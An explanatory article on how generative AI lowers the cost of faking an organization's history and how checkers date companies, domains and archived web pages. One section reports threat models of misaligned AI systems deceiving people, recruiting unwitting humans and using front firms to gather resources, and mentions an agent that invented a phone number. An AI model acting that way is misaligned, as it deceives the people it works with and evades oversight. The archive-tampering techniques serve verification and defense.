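# How far AI can fake an organization's track record, and how to check one

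## What an organization's past can prove

An organization's track record is the set of traces of its past activity that an outsider can examine, such as an entry in a company register, old copies of its website, articles that mention it and people who once worked there. Banks, employers, suppliers and regulators examine these traces before they trust an organization with money, goods, data or work. This is called due diligence, and a checker is anyone who does it, from a bank's compliance office to a person with an unexpected job offer. Checkers have to watch for fabricated organizations, which are those where somebody has invented the stated identity, staff, history or purpose to deceive others. A fabricated organization that hides who is behind it is also a front.

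Using generative AI, one person can now put up a website with a staff page and an invented company history in an afternoon. A checker therefore needs evidence that nobody could have made that quickly.

ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* describes how reporters at the American newsroom checked a company's track record in 2026. They were about to publish an investigation of a Texas businessman who, as far as they could tell, was struggling to finance a single oil refinery. Then they found a website for another company he had incorporated. The site described a business with more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage at six hubs around the world. The reporters searched for the executives and found no trace of them. The site's Texas phone numbers were listed elsewhere online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an OB-GYN office, and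 every number the reporters called was dead. The source code contained a note inviting the site's maker to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". Registration data showed that the domain was created that same year. A company of that name was on the register, but nearly everything the website added appeared to be fiction, and the reporters never learned who had put the site up or why. Apart from the note in the code, the evidence against the site came from records and phone lines that its maker did not control.

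### The signals and who checks them

A company registration proves that somebody filed papers on a certain day and that a registry accepted them. It proves little about what the company does. In *Getting Companies House in order*, the British consumer group Which? tells readers never to assume that a firm is legitimate merely because it appears on Companies House, the UK register. The group gave that advice before new identity checks for company officers came into force, and it thought the checks might take years to reach companies already on the register.

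The age of a domain name is the next thing most checkers look up. Registration data, available through the lookup systems WHOIS and RDAP, show when someone created, renewed and last changed a domain. Commercial checkers use them in a simple way. The advice in Creditsafe's *How to Check If a Company Is Legitimate in 2026*, a guide from a firm that sells credit reports, is to hold the claimed decades of experience against the domain's creation date. (It also suggests looking at the address in satellite images, to see whether a supposed manufacturer occupies a warehouse or somebody's kitchen.)

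Two other records can date a website. Passive DNS databases record which servers a domain name was seen pointing to, and when. Certificate Transparency logs are public, append-only lists of the security certificates that websites obtain, with dates. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, counts both among the standard tools of open-source investigation. Web archives also keep dated copies of web pages, called snapshots, so a checker can see what a site looked like in 2018 or find that the archive has no copy from that year.

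Press mentions, former employees and clients are harder to look up than registry records, but they are often better evidence. A newspaper article about a firm from 2016 suggests that the firm was doing something worth reporting at the time. A former employee can describe things that registries don't record, such as what the work was, who ran the office and why people left. A client can confirm that goods arrived, as long as the checker finds the client's phone number independently rather than from the firm's own reference sheet.

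People who check an organization's track record have very unequal resources. Banks and regulators have staff and paid databases, and investigative newsrooms have time. Someone approached out of the blue may have only a search engine and fifteen minutes, but that can be enough. Press Gazette's *Dubious B2B sites suspected of using AI-generated reporters* describes a public-relations consultant in the security industry who received an interview request from a trade website she had never heard of in more than 15 years in the field. She found no earlier articles by the journalist, noticed that his LinkedIn profile was thin, and ran the site's headshots through an image search, which suggested AI had made them. She declined the interview.

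She knew her industry, though, and was still in it. By contrast, officials who leave government may lose access to the information that would help them judge whether a company is genuine, says Holden Triplett, a former director of counterintelligence at the US National Security Council, in NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*, a report on a CNN investigation. He proposes that the government run background checks for them before they accept an offer.

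### Self-declared and independent dates

Most of these signals are about as reliable as the dates attached to them. A self-declared date comes from the organization, such as "founded in 2015" on its home page. An independent date comes from a record made at the time by a party the organization doesn't control, such as a registry or a web archive.

A consulting firm's blog may have a post dated March 2019, but whoever runs the blog can type in any date. If the domain's registration data, passive DNS observations and snapshots all begin in 2026, then very probably nobody read that post at that address in 2019. The firm may still be honest, since companies do change domains and move their old posts. But in that case the earlier domain has its own records, and the firm can name it in a one-line email. Until it does, the firm's own claim is the only evidence for its history between 2019 and 2026.

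A single page can show both dates its owner entered and dates the platform recorded. A LinkedIn user may type in a job that started in 2012, but LinkedIn itself records the month the account was created and shows it in the "About this profile" panel. CBS News' *Fake job seekers are flooding the market, thanks to AI* recommends that panel to employers who suspect an applicant is invented. It is just as useful for checking a firm's staff and supposed former staff. Company registers also mix the two kinds of information, since the registry sets the date of incorporation but whoever files the documents supplies the names and addresses.

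The dates an organization gives for its own work are sometimes obviously false. One of the fake consultancies that surfaced in 2026 advertised "recent" publications dated months in the future, according to *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. But an ordinary false date looks exactly like a true one, and a checker can tell them apart only with a record from another source.

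Independent dates also have limits. A domain record from 2015 proves that somebody held the name that year, but not that the holder was the same firm or did any consulting, which leaves considerable room for deception.

### Four ways to obtain a past

Someone who wants a past for an organization can invent it, wait for it, inherit it or borrow it.

Inventing a past costs money, mostly for writers, designers and photographers, and AI has removed most of that expense. The online shops in ABC News' *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers* are a small-scale example. One advertised the stock of a retiring craftsman who had supposedly made flat caps by hand since 1973. A customer in Illinois ordered some and added a tip, then grew suspicious when an update showed that his caps were coming from mainland China. At least three shops, each under a different first name, told much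 the same story of a cap-maker closing down after decades in business. In such cases, the whole past consists of dates the shop declared itself and matching pictures.

Invented claims can, however, appear to be independently confirmed. When the ProPublica reporters searched for an award that the oil-storage website listed, Google's AI-written summary named the company among its notable recent recipients. They also cite a BBC reporter who published a made-up article calling himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, after which Google's AI and ChatGPT both repeated the claim. Such a summary only repeats the organization's own claim, so it does not give a checker a second source.

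A faker can get genuine dates by registering a company and a domain, doing little with them, and waiting while the registry and the archives build up a record. This takes little money, but the faker has to start years before the need arises and hope that nobody takes an interest in the meantime. Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) reports that researchers found a network of probably fraudulent websites that had operated as far back as 2021. In May 2025, one firm in the network was advertising for a remote policy analyst at more than $8,500 a month. It is unknown whether anyone let the sites age on purpose, but the effect on a checker who looks only at a domain's age would be the same.

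An inherited past is a genuine history that belonged to someone else and came with a purchased or abandoned company, domain or name. The simplest example is a shelf company, which its founder registers, leaves inactive and later sells with its original registration date. The main cost is again money, but it goes to a seller rather than to writers and designers, so AI does not obviously reduce it. Any lookup will confirm the dates because they are true. However, the history tends to lack continuity. For example, the registration may date from 2012, while website snapshots from that year show an unrelated florist.

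A borrowed past is credibility taken from a real organization through a license, a partnership, a copied identity or a quoted client. The main difficulty is getting the other party to cooperate. A license needs a licensor, and a real testimonial needs a client willing to give one. A copied identity needs no cooperation because the other party doesn't know about it, and it lasts until somebody asks them. The fake consultancy that listed publications with future dates also displayed the registration number of an unrelated London charity. The oil-storage website gave the office address of the businessman's refinery company, whose lawyer wrote to demand its removal and denied any connection.

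The oil-storage website also shows how easily the methods combine. Its maker attached an invented staff and history to a real company registration, so a checker who confirmed only the registration would have accepted the website as genuine.

### The claim, and two doubts about it

All this suggests that AI makes it easy to invent a past, but that independent dates and real witnesses are still slow or expensive to obtain. A faker can still get them by waiting or by buying them. A real witness is a person who dealt with the organization at the time and whom the checker can find without the organization's help.

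The claim is about how much it takes to forge a track record. A genuine past doesn't show that an organization is honest, since firms with long, well-recorded histories commit fraud too. A short past isn't suspicious in itself either, as with a startup that says it opened in March and whose records begin in March. There is reason for suspicion when an organization claims a longer or larger past than other people recorded.

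AI could undermine the claim in two ways. It might make waiting and inheriting more effective, for instance by generating plausible activity for many dormant companies while they age. Or it might pose convincingly as a witness, such as a former employee, on the telephone.

Two doubts apply even without such advances. First, an organization can buy a past, and not only by buying an old company. Press Gazette's *Fake Forbes websites and the PR agency offering guaranteed coverage* describes imitation editions of well-known magazines that appear to be full of paid promotion. Second, many targets seem never to check an organization's past. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a fake consultancy in 2018 drew more than 400 résumés from American military and other former federal workers in sensitive jobs.

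### Why the question matters for AI

An AI system, and not only a person, could be behind an invented firm. A system that pursued aims its developers never intended would still need property, equipment and physical labour, and several writers expect it to get them through people. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could win human allies by deception, threats or genuine promises and have them rent servers and buildings, which the authorities would struggle to detect because on paper the property would belong to humans. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the idea to ordinary crime, with AI agents hiring workers on freelance platforms who may not know what they are helping with. One marketplace that lets AI agents hire people had more than 11,000 job ads in February 2026, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn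 to humans for manual labor tasks*, although Krook notes that some users call it a scam. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes well-meaning sellers of computing power who never learn that their customer is a harmful AI agent, because the payments are pseudonymous. Bollinger and colleagues list labour, computing power and money among the things such a system would gather. They judged in June 2026 that AI had not fully shown the necessary capabilities but that the gap was closing fast, and they cite a trial in which an agent invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs. People already use AI to recruit through invented firms. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized 13 websites used in this way, most of them for sham consultancies.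 A person or an AI system would not need a firm to get help from people who ask no questions, but an invented firm could supply the name, address and history that others will want.

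## Dating the company and its domain name

For almost any organization, a stranger can find out in about a minute when the company was incorporated and when its domain name was registered. A registry recorded each date at the time, so both dates are independent. But people sell companies and domain names, or abandon them and others pick them up, and the new owner often keeps the original date. A checker who finds "2014" in a register still has to find out who owned the company or domain name then.

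### What a company register proves

A registry dates each document it accepts, starting with the incorporation papers, so a company's entry amounts to a dated list of filings. A company can have such an entry without ever having had a customer, an office or an employee, and its incorporation date stays the same when its shares are sold.

A company's entry in a register doesn't prove that it has premises or does business. An extended-validation (EV) website certificate gives the legal name of the organization that runs a site, and the issuer must investigate the organization before granting one. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, a rulebook agreed between certificate issuers and browser makers, requires separate checks of legal existence, physical existence and operational existence (business activity). The issuer confirms legal existence with the registry and must refuse a company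 that the registry labels inactive. Physical existence requires a real place of business; a mail drop doesn't count. If no independent directory or official source lists the address, the issuer may need a report from someone who visited, with photographs and a note of any permanent sign or evidence of ongoing work.

The address check is weaker, though, when the official record already contains a business address. The issuer may then rely on that address and the applicant's own statement that it operates there. Whoever filed the company's papers supplied the address, so both pieces of evidence can come from the applicant.

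### How a shelf company looks on paper

Someone who buys a shelf company gets a registration date but no existing business. Such sales are usually legal, and some buyers only want to avoid the paperwork of forming a company. Registers generally carry no notice of the sale, but the buyer nearly always has to file changes afterwards, and each filing is dated.

Anyone can use the UK register to read a company's former names, its officers and when they took office, its changes of address and its accounts, free of charge. If the only director resigned, a stranger replaced her, and the company changed its name and registered office, all within a month or two, the company probably changed hands then. Any one of these changes is ordinary by itself, since founders retire and firms rebrand and move.

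Accounts are better evidence. A British company with no significant transactions in a year can file dormant accounts. A run of them from 2015 to 2023 is very hard to reconcile with a website that lists clients from those years, unless another company did the work, in which case the firm should be able to name that company. It is a milder warning sign if a company files only the legal minimum for most of a decade and then suddenly starts to report loans, share issues and income. The absence of dormant accounts proves much less, because small companies can publish little more than a short balance sheet.

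How much a checker can learn about a company depends on the register. Delaware's free company search, for instance, gives the date of formation and the registered agent's name but no directors or owners, so a Delaware company can change owners without an ordinary checker being able to tell.

### Identity checks in Britain and ownership reports in America

Companies House used to take directors' names largely on trust. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and people with significant control (those who own or control a company under certain legal tests) have had to prove who they are, either through a government login or through an authorised provider such as an accountant. People already in those positions had a twelve-month transition. According to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026), 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11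 November 2026, and another 11.4% were in a compliance or enforcement process. The registrar had verified 12.18 million appointments by then, but according to Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, this figure counts positions rather than people, so someone with ten directorships can appear ten times.

When the scheme began, Companies House (2025) said it would make it harder to form companies under fake or stolen identities, and easier to connect one person's directorships. There is some evidence for the first claim. ABC Money reports that better detection stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, over 2,700 of them attempts to form a company. The penalties so far are small. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* describes the first prosecutions of unverified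 directors. One director was fined £166 after she signed company accounts while unverified and completed the check about nine months late, shortly before her court date.

The identity checks help less with dating a company. They establish that a director is a real person, but a real person can lend their name to a firm that somebody else runs. The checks also aren't retroactive, so a director who resigned in 2019 never had to verify their identity, and an invented founder could still be listed among the former officers. According to Mondaq's *Company Law*, people who file documents on companies' behalf remain outside the scheme until November 2027 at the earliest. Companies House plans to mark overdue checks on the public register but has not said when. For now, a checker can look up when each director's verification is due.

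In the United States, a federal law had required most small companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. This made little difference to private checkers, because FinCEN's database was never open to the public. They still have only the state registers and whatever the company chooses to disclose.

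### When age becomes an entry requirement

Some institutions treat a company's age as a test in itself. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, an EV certificate issuer can accept any one of four things as proof of operational existence:

- registry records showing that the company has existed for at least three years
- a current listing in an approved independent or tax source
- documents about an active current account, direct from a regulated bank
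- a letter from a lawyer or accountant confirming such an account

A company less than three years old can still qualify by opening a bank account, even if it was formed last month. A company registered in 2019 meets this requirement even if it has never done business, although it still has to pass the other checks. A company can also meet the requirement through a parent, subsidiary or affiliate that has existed for three years.

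Microsoft did set a minimum age for organizations using its signing service, which lets software developers sign their programs so that Windows can check who published them. In 2025, Microsoft's *Trusted Signing FAQ* stated that validation would fail for any organization founded less than three years earlier. Microsoft enforced this rule. In Microsoft Q&A's *identity validation for code signing* (2024), an employee told a rejected applicant that public records showed it had been incorporated less than three years before. In April 2025, a Microsoft employee posting as IanCS_MSFT (2025) announced a further restriction in *Trusted Signing Public Preview Update*, limiting new sign-ups to American and Canadian organizations with three years or more of "verifiable history".

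Microsoft seems to have since dropped its minimum-age rule. Its *Artifact Signing FAQ*, which covers the same service under its new name, lists eligible countries but no minimum age. Consistent with this, a developer on the JUCE forum's *Code signing and ov/ev certificates* (2025) reported getting a one-year-old company accepted, though this is a single anonymous post. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, applicants must now provide a business identifier, a website, a company email address and government identification from a named representative. Any further documents Microsoft requests must date from the past twelve months, and it may want proof that the domain is registered in the organization's name.

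These checks are probably harder to pass with a shelf company than an age limit was. The buyer of an old enough company meets a three-year rule on the day of purchase, and the rule gives old, empty companies some of their resale value. Recent documents and an identified person at least tie the application to somebody who is there now. Like the incorporation date, though, they don't show what the organization was doing three years ago.

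### The life of a domain name

Domain names have their own registries. A registry runs an ending such as .com or .de, registrars sell names under it, and the buyer is the registrant, as Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, explain. Nobody buys a name outright. Registrants pay for a year or more at a time, and a name they stop paying for eventually goes back on the market. For .com and other generic endings, Lever, Walls and colleagues, in *Domain-Z*, a 2016 study of expired domains, describe the process roughly like this:

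1. Somebody registers a free name. The registry records the creation date, and later renewals leave it unchanged.
2. The registrar has to send reminders about a month and a week before the registration expires, and once more within five days afterwards.
3. If the registrant still doesn't renew, the registrar typically deletes the name within 45 days of expiry. The website and email normally stop working.
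4. For the next 30 days the old registrant can recover the name, usually at a higher price.
5. Five days later the registry releases it. Anybody can now register the name, and the registry records a new creation date.

The creation date therefore marks the start of the current unbroken registration. A change of owner resets it only if the name was deleted first. A sale or a transfer to another registrar doesn't reset it. Registrars also auction many expired names before deleting them, and the winner keeps the old date. A firm that bought its name last month may thus show a creation date of 2009. Even when the creation date is last month, somebody else may have held the name for twenty years before it was deleted.

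A new registration date can also have an innocent cause, because organizations sometimes forget to renew their domain names. *Panning for gold.com*, by Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues, mentions that Foursquare and the Dallas Cowboys both forgot in 2010. An owner who renews within the recovery period keeps the original date. After that, the owner has to register the name again, if nobody else has taken it, and the name gets a new date.

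The public record rarely shows who owned a domain, because registrars have hidden most registrants' names since European privacy law tightened in 2018. The record includes a "last updated" date, but a renewal or technical change can alter it as easily as a sale. Country endings have their own rules. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) reports that lookups for German .de names don't return a registration date and that Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server.

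### Filling in the years between

Registries don't publish a domain name's full history, so researchers reconstruct it from records of when the name was active. A name works only while it is registered, so Thottungal Valapu and colleagues treat it as registered on any day it appears in the registry's list of active domains or answers a query. They then look for gaps between those days. A name takes about 80 days to go from expiry to release, so a gap of 80 days or more suggests that the registry deleted the name and somebody registered it again. They also check the official creation date. If it falls in the middle of an apparently continuous run, a new registrant must have caught the name almost as soon as it became free.

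The method can't detect the sale of a domain that was never deleted, because the sale leaves no gap in registration and no new creation date. Its designers acknowledge this major limitation.

Passive DNS records can sometimes fill that gap. They can show, for example, that a domain pointed to a university's server until 2017, then to a "for sale" page, then to a new hosting company. Several years on a sales page are much more significant than a change of server alone, which means little because firms often switch hosts.

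Sometimes a checker can see that a domain expired. Lever and colleagues traced an odd fault at Benedictine University in the United States to a company whose servers helped direct the university's internet traffic. In October 2012 that company's own domain began to point to servers that its registrar used only for names awaiting renewal or deletion. A search-engine marketing firm then bought the expired name. After that, some visitors looking for the university landed on an advertising site, while others got through because the university's remaining servers still worked. A checker who finds a registrar's holding servers partway through a firm's supposed history has good reason to ask who owned the name before and after that point.

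Passive DNS data is also incomplete. A database contains only the lookups that its sensors captured, so a domain with a dozen visitors a month may have almost no records.

Certificate Transparency logs record the certificates issued to websites. Certificates expire, many of them after 90 days, so a site in continuous use leaves a trail of dated entries. Each entry shows that somebody controlled the domain when the certificate was issued. About 95% of logged certificates show nothing more, because the issuer checks only control of the domain. EV certificates and some others also include the organization's legal name. If a certificate from 2018 lists a different company for the same domain, the checker has identified a previous owner, which registration data would almost never reveal. The logs are patchy before about 2018, when Chrome began requiring certificates to be logged, so a missing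 certificate from 2013 is no cause for suspicion.

A certificate's issue date is the one to use, because the certificate can remain valid after its holder has lost the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains over about six months and found that roughly 2.7% of the active ones had outlasted the domain's registration. Among the leftover certificates whose end they could observe, the median lasted another 75 days, and issuers had revoked only 4.3%.

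### How often old names find new owners

Miramirkhani and colleagues followed 28 million expiring domains in 2017 and found that new registrants picked up only about 10%, mostly on the day of release. Domains caught immediately were older than those left alone (49 months on average, against 32) and more likely to have copies in the Wayback Machine, the largest web archive (10.8%, against 3.2%). Buyers' preference for older names isn't evidence that they were forging histories, because an established name also brings visitors and links from other sites, and most buyers were speculators hoping to resell. Under 11% of the caught names went on to host real web content.

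Some buyers exploit the reputation that passes to a new owner along with a domain, which Lever and colleagues call "residual trust". Over six years of data, they found 27,758 domains that appeared on public blacklists only after they had expired and changed hands, about 8.7% of all blacklisted domains in the study. They found another 238,279 that malicious software contacted after re-registration. The blacklist cases rose from 784 in 2009 to 2012 combined to more than 9,000 in 2014.

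For *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (2022), Miramirkhani and colleagues registered 201 expired domains at ordinary prices, choosing names that the professional buyers had passed over but that had once received a lot of traffic. Over four months the domains drew 650.7 million requests from about 5.5 million internet addresses. Many of the requests came from software still trying to contact a service that its operator had shut down. The researchers worked out what 128 of the domains had been used for from the traffic, old references on other sites and web archives. A checker can also use the old references and archives. If they show that a think tank's domain once belonged to a torrent tracker or an internet radio station, the checker has reason to ask the think tank about the change.

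The most recent large measurement comes from EchoLoc, a system that Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues ran for 32 days in July and August 2025 and describe in *Echoes of the Past*. When a newly registered domain appears in its constant feed of registration data, EchoLoc searches older records for the same name with an earlier creation date. A match means that somebody has re-registered an expired domain. EchoLoc then narrows the list to names that customers of Infoblox, a large network-security company, looked up. If Infoblox has not already listed a name as a threat, EchoLoc captures the website, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores how dangerous it looks. A conventional classifier combines those scores with features of the page to classify the site. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 sites that a security professional had labelled by hand, and it was right 98.1% of the time in testing.

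| Stage of the EchoLoc study | Domains |
|---|---|
| Registrations observed | 144.6 million |
| Re-registrations of expired names | 1.5 million |
| Re-registered names that customers looked up | 66,000 |
| Of those, malicious | 9,171 (13.9%) |

The paper describes the 144.6 million as "new" registrations in one place and total registrations in another. Total is far more plausible, because only a few hundred million domains are registered worldwide. The 1.5 million figure is more useful, and works out to about 46,600 expired names passing to new registrants each day. The 13.9% applies only to names that someone at an Infoblox customer looked up, which excludes home users and much of the world.

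Many of the sites counted as "malicious" are also unlike a fake consultancy. Of the 3,841 dangerous sites that were new to Infoblox, the language model classified 3,039 as gambling. One domain, first registered in 1998, had belonged to a golf club for nearly two decades and now offered a slot-machine app. EchoLoc's classifier checks for signs such as hidden code and words like "casino" and "bitcoin", so a serious-looking website with a staff page and some policy papers might well be classified as benign. EchoLoc also can't detect domains bought before deletion, and it treats anyone who registers a name after deletion as a new owner, which is usually but not always correct.

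Letting a domain age before using it is harder to measure than re-registration, because nothing happens for most of the wait. Much research on malicious domains excludes aged domains by design. Nosyk and colleagues, for example, counted only phishing domains blocklisted within 90 days of registration, to avoid blaming the owners of hacked websites. Such a study can't show how often criminals let a domain age first.

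Unit 42's *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* looked for aged domains in 2021. It started from the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid spying software in a company's routine updates. In 2018 the hackers had registered the domain they would use to control the software, but they barely used it until March 2020, when its traffic began to rise to around 165 times the earlier level. Unit 42 then searched for other domains that suddenly became busy after months or years of little traffic. It found tens of thousands a day and reported that 22.27% were malicious, suspicious or unsafe for work.

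That percentage sounds worse than it is. The body of the same article gives 24.8%, made up of 3.8% malicious, 19% suspicious and 2% unsafe for work, and "suspicious" includes parked pages and sites with too little content to classify. The malicious share was still three times the 1.27% that Unit 42 found among newly registered domains. But Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such domains, and it selected its sample for sudden bursts of traffic, which a fake consultancy that emails forty people a month would never produce. The finding does show that some attackers wait two years for a domain to look respectable, and that a rule of treating old domains as probably safe would have let the SolarWinds domain through.

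None of these studies counted invented firms, so they can't be used to estimate what share of firms with old domains are fake. They do show that domain names constantly change hands and that some new owners want the name's existing reputation.

### A timeline that disagrees with itself

Suppose an institute called Calder Fenn Research invites someone to write a paid report. Its website says it has done "independent policy research since 2014" and lists publications from 2016 to 2019. The institute, its domain and all the records below are invented for this example.

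| Date | Source | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to March 2021 | Passive DNS | The domain points to one small hosting company |
| March 2014 | Company register | Incorporation, under a different name |
| 2015 to 2024 | Company register | Dormant accounts every year |
| 2017 to 2020 | Certificate logs | Yearly certificates naming a veterinary practice |
| March to April 2021 | Passive DNS | A registrar's holding servers, then nothing |
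| 17 May 2021 | Registration data | The domain's creation date |
| May 2021 to September 2025 | Passive DNS | Servers that show "for sale" pages |
| September 2025 | Company register | New director, name and address within nine days |
| October 2025 | Certificate logs and passive DNS | First certificate since 2020, and a new web host |

The company dates from 2014 and the domain from 2021. Other records make it very unlikely that a change of web address explains the gap. The domain belonged to a vet, who let it lapse in March 2021, and the interval before the new creation date is about as long as deletion and release would take. The domain was then on sale for four years. When the institute's website went up in October 2025, the creation date stayed at 2021, as it would after an ordinary sale. The records can't prove that there was a sale, because the registrar hides the registrant's name,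 and the institute's founders could have bought the domain in 2021 and parked it themselves. In either case, the institute wasn't publishing there in 2016, when the address belonged to the vet. An archive may hold the practice's old pages.

The company has the same problem. Its incorporation date is genuine, but it reported no significant business for ten years and then acquired a new director, name and address in little more than a week. The table contains no evidence of a working research institute before the autumn of 2025.

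This still isn't proof of fraud. A group of academics might have worked together informally since 2014, published through a university, and bought a ready-made company when they wanted one. If so, they used other email addresses and probably another website in those years. The checker can ask for these and run the same lookups on them, which takes perhaps ten minutes. Sending only a PDF with "2016" on the cover doesn't help, because a language model could have written it recently and the date again comes only from the institute.

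## Reading web archive snapshots

Domain records can show that a vet once held an institute's web address, but not what was on the website. To see that, a checker needs a web archive such as the Wayback Machine. It is run by the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library that began copying web pages in 1996 and had captured more than a trillion by June 2026, according to its *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026). The copies often outlast the sites, which let reporters reconstruct the invented sellers behind the booby-trapped pagers of 2024.

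A 2017 snapshot that lists forty clients proves only that the firm claimed forty clients in 2017. It is still much better evidence than a list that first appears in 2026, because it's unlikely that anyone in 2017 was preparing for this check.

### How an archive captures and dates a page

Archives use crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. A crawler requests a page much as a browser does, and the archive stores what the site's server sends, along with the date and time on the archive's own clock. Readers can also submit pages that the crawlers have missed, as SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* explains. The archive keeps earlier captures when it adds new ones, so a popular page may have thousands.

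The site's owner controls what the server sends but can't set the date the archive gives a snapshot. A snapshot of a backdated blog post therefore has the date of the crawler's visit. The owner can request a capture today and can sometimes block crawlers, but can't request a capture for a past date.

Most pages consist of many files, including text, images and scripts (small programs that run in the reader's browser). The crawler collects these files separately, sometimes months apart, and each gets its own date. The archive also rewrites the addresses inside the page so that they lead to its own copies. When someone opens the snapshot, the browser reassembles the page from those copies. If the archive has no copy of a logo from the right day, it normally supplies the one closest in date, so a page from 2014 may appear with a logo from 2017. Such mismatches are common and usually accidental.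 Ainsworth and colleagues titled a 2015 paper *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*.

The closest-date rule also applies to whole pages. A snapshot's web address usually includes its date, and several archives redirect to the nearest capture when they have none from that date. In a study of archive security, *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) used addresses dated 2050 that led to existing captures. A link with "2016" in it may open a page captured last month, so the checker should read the date after the page has loaded.

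### How researchers changed an old Reuters page

In 2017, University of Washington researchers Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed how a 2011 snapshot of the Reuters website appeared to visitors, without breaking into the archive's servers. *Rewriting History* describes how they did it. The snapshot relied on material from another domain that nobody owned any longer, so the researchers bought that domain and used it to replace text and images in the snapshot with implausible ones. Anyone who opened the snapshot in the archive would have seen the changes. The researchers switched the attack off after confirming that it worked.

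These attacks exploit the way a browser reassembles an archived page. Sometimes the page still requests a file from the live web, and whoever now owns that file's address can send anything. In other cases the archive never saved a file, and the new owner of its address can put a file there and ask the archive to save it. Under the closest-date rule, the new file then appears in the old page. Lerner and colleagues found that a large fraction of archived pages were vulnerable to at least one of their attacks, but in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could carry it out.

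In response, the Internet Archive began instructing browsers not to load anything from outside the archive when they display a snapshot. It also added a list of when each part of a page was captured, which readers can open through the "About this capture" link. Readers can use this list to detect a substitution, although it can't prevent one.

The digital-preservation specialist David Rosenthal thought the paper's title was misleading because the attacks changed how pages were displayed, not the archive's files. In *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (DSHR's Blog, 2017), he wrote that the Wayback Machine very probably delivers the same file its crawler collected, but that the page on the reader's screen may look different from the original. He advised anyone using a snapshot for a critical purpose, such as legal evidence, to rely on the stored source rather than a picture of the page.

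### What site owners can do to their own snapshots

Lerner and colleagues had mostly studied attacks on other people's pages. Kirchner and colleagues studied what owners could do to snapshots of their own sites, which is closer to what a fabricated organization could do. They set up test sites on ten domains and asked each of eight archives to save at least 195 pages. Every page had an unguessable address, so its first visitor had to be the archive's crawler. The researchers recorded where each crawler connected from and technical details of the connection.

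Most of the crawlers were easy to recognize. The Wayback Machine's crawler used 19 IP addresses, all within the Internet Archive's own network. All 19 had appeared by the 21st saved page. Archive.today, another popular archive, used 47 addresses across 27 networks, and new ones kept appearing.

The study describes two kinds of adversary. One, the evasive adversary, makes the capture differ from what ordinary visitors see. The server can recognize the crawler and send it a different page, or nothing. The page can also include a script that changes its text only in the archive. A website can tell browsers not to run one of its own scripts, but all eight archives dropped that instruction when they copied a page, so a script that had never run on the live site could run in the snapshot.

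An anachronistic adversary changes what a snapshot displays after the capture. The owner hides a script in the page before the archive copies it. Whenever someone opens the snapshot, the script fetches new material and rewrites the page on the reader's screen. The material can come from the live web or from a file the owner had the archive save later, and the owner can replace it repeatedly. The Wayback Machine's 2017 protection should have blocked material from the live web, but the researchers got around it by using some of the archive's own pages that lacked the protection.

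All eight archives were vulnerable to at least one group of attacks, and seven to changes after capture.

| Archive | Capture can differ from the live page | Later change using the live web | Later change using a newer archived file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Archive.today | Yes | No | No |
| Perma.cc | Yes | Yes | No |
| Megalodon | Yes | In one viewing mode | In one viewing mode |
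| Ghost Archive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arquivo.pt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FreezePage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conifer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Archive.today resisted later changes because it removes working scripts and keeps only how the finished page looked. But a site's owner could block the crawlers of such archives and admit only those whose snapshots can be changed later. Kirchner and colleagues warn that ordinary users can't see the traces of these attacks and that even experts would struggle to spot them.

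The researchers tried the attacks only on their own sites, and their results describe the archives as they were in early 2025. They contacted all eight archives that April, and all but Megalodon replied. Perma.cc, which Harvard's library runs, had published fixes by the end of the month. The Internet Archive said in mid-May that it was still considering the findings.

### Whether anyone can forge an earlier capture

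None of these attacks creates a capture with an earlier date. The attacker changes the displayed content without modifying the stored snapshot, according to *Memories at risk* (2025), a statement from TU Braunschweig, Kirchner's university. How much this helps a faker depends on who controlled the website when the archive copied it.

The attacks don't help an organization that launched its site in 2026 on a brand-new domain claim a history from 2016, because the domain has no 2016 snapshot to change.

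The buyer of an old domain is in a slightly better position. The old snapshots contain the previous owner's pages, so the buyer could not have hidden a script in them. But the buyer now controls every address on the domain, including those of images and other files that the archive never collected. In principle, the buyer could supply a missing file and have it appear inside an old page. This works only if the page lacks a suitable file, and the new file's capture date would be years later than the page's.

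The attacks are most useful to someone who has held the domain all along and planted the script at the start. Someone who began in 2026 could have five years of snapshots with real dates by 2031, and decide only then what those snapshots would show. A faker could also publish ordinary pages and wait, but would then have to decide in 2026 what kind of organization to pretend to be.

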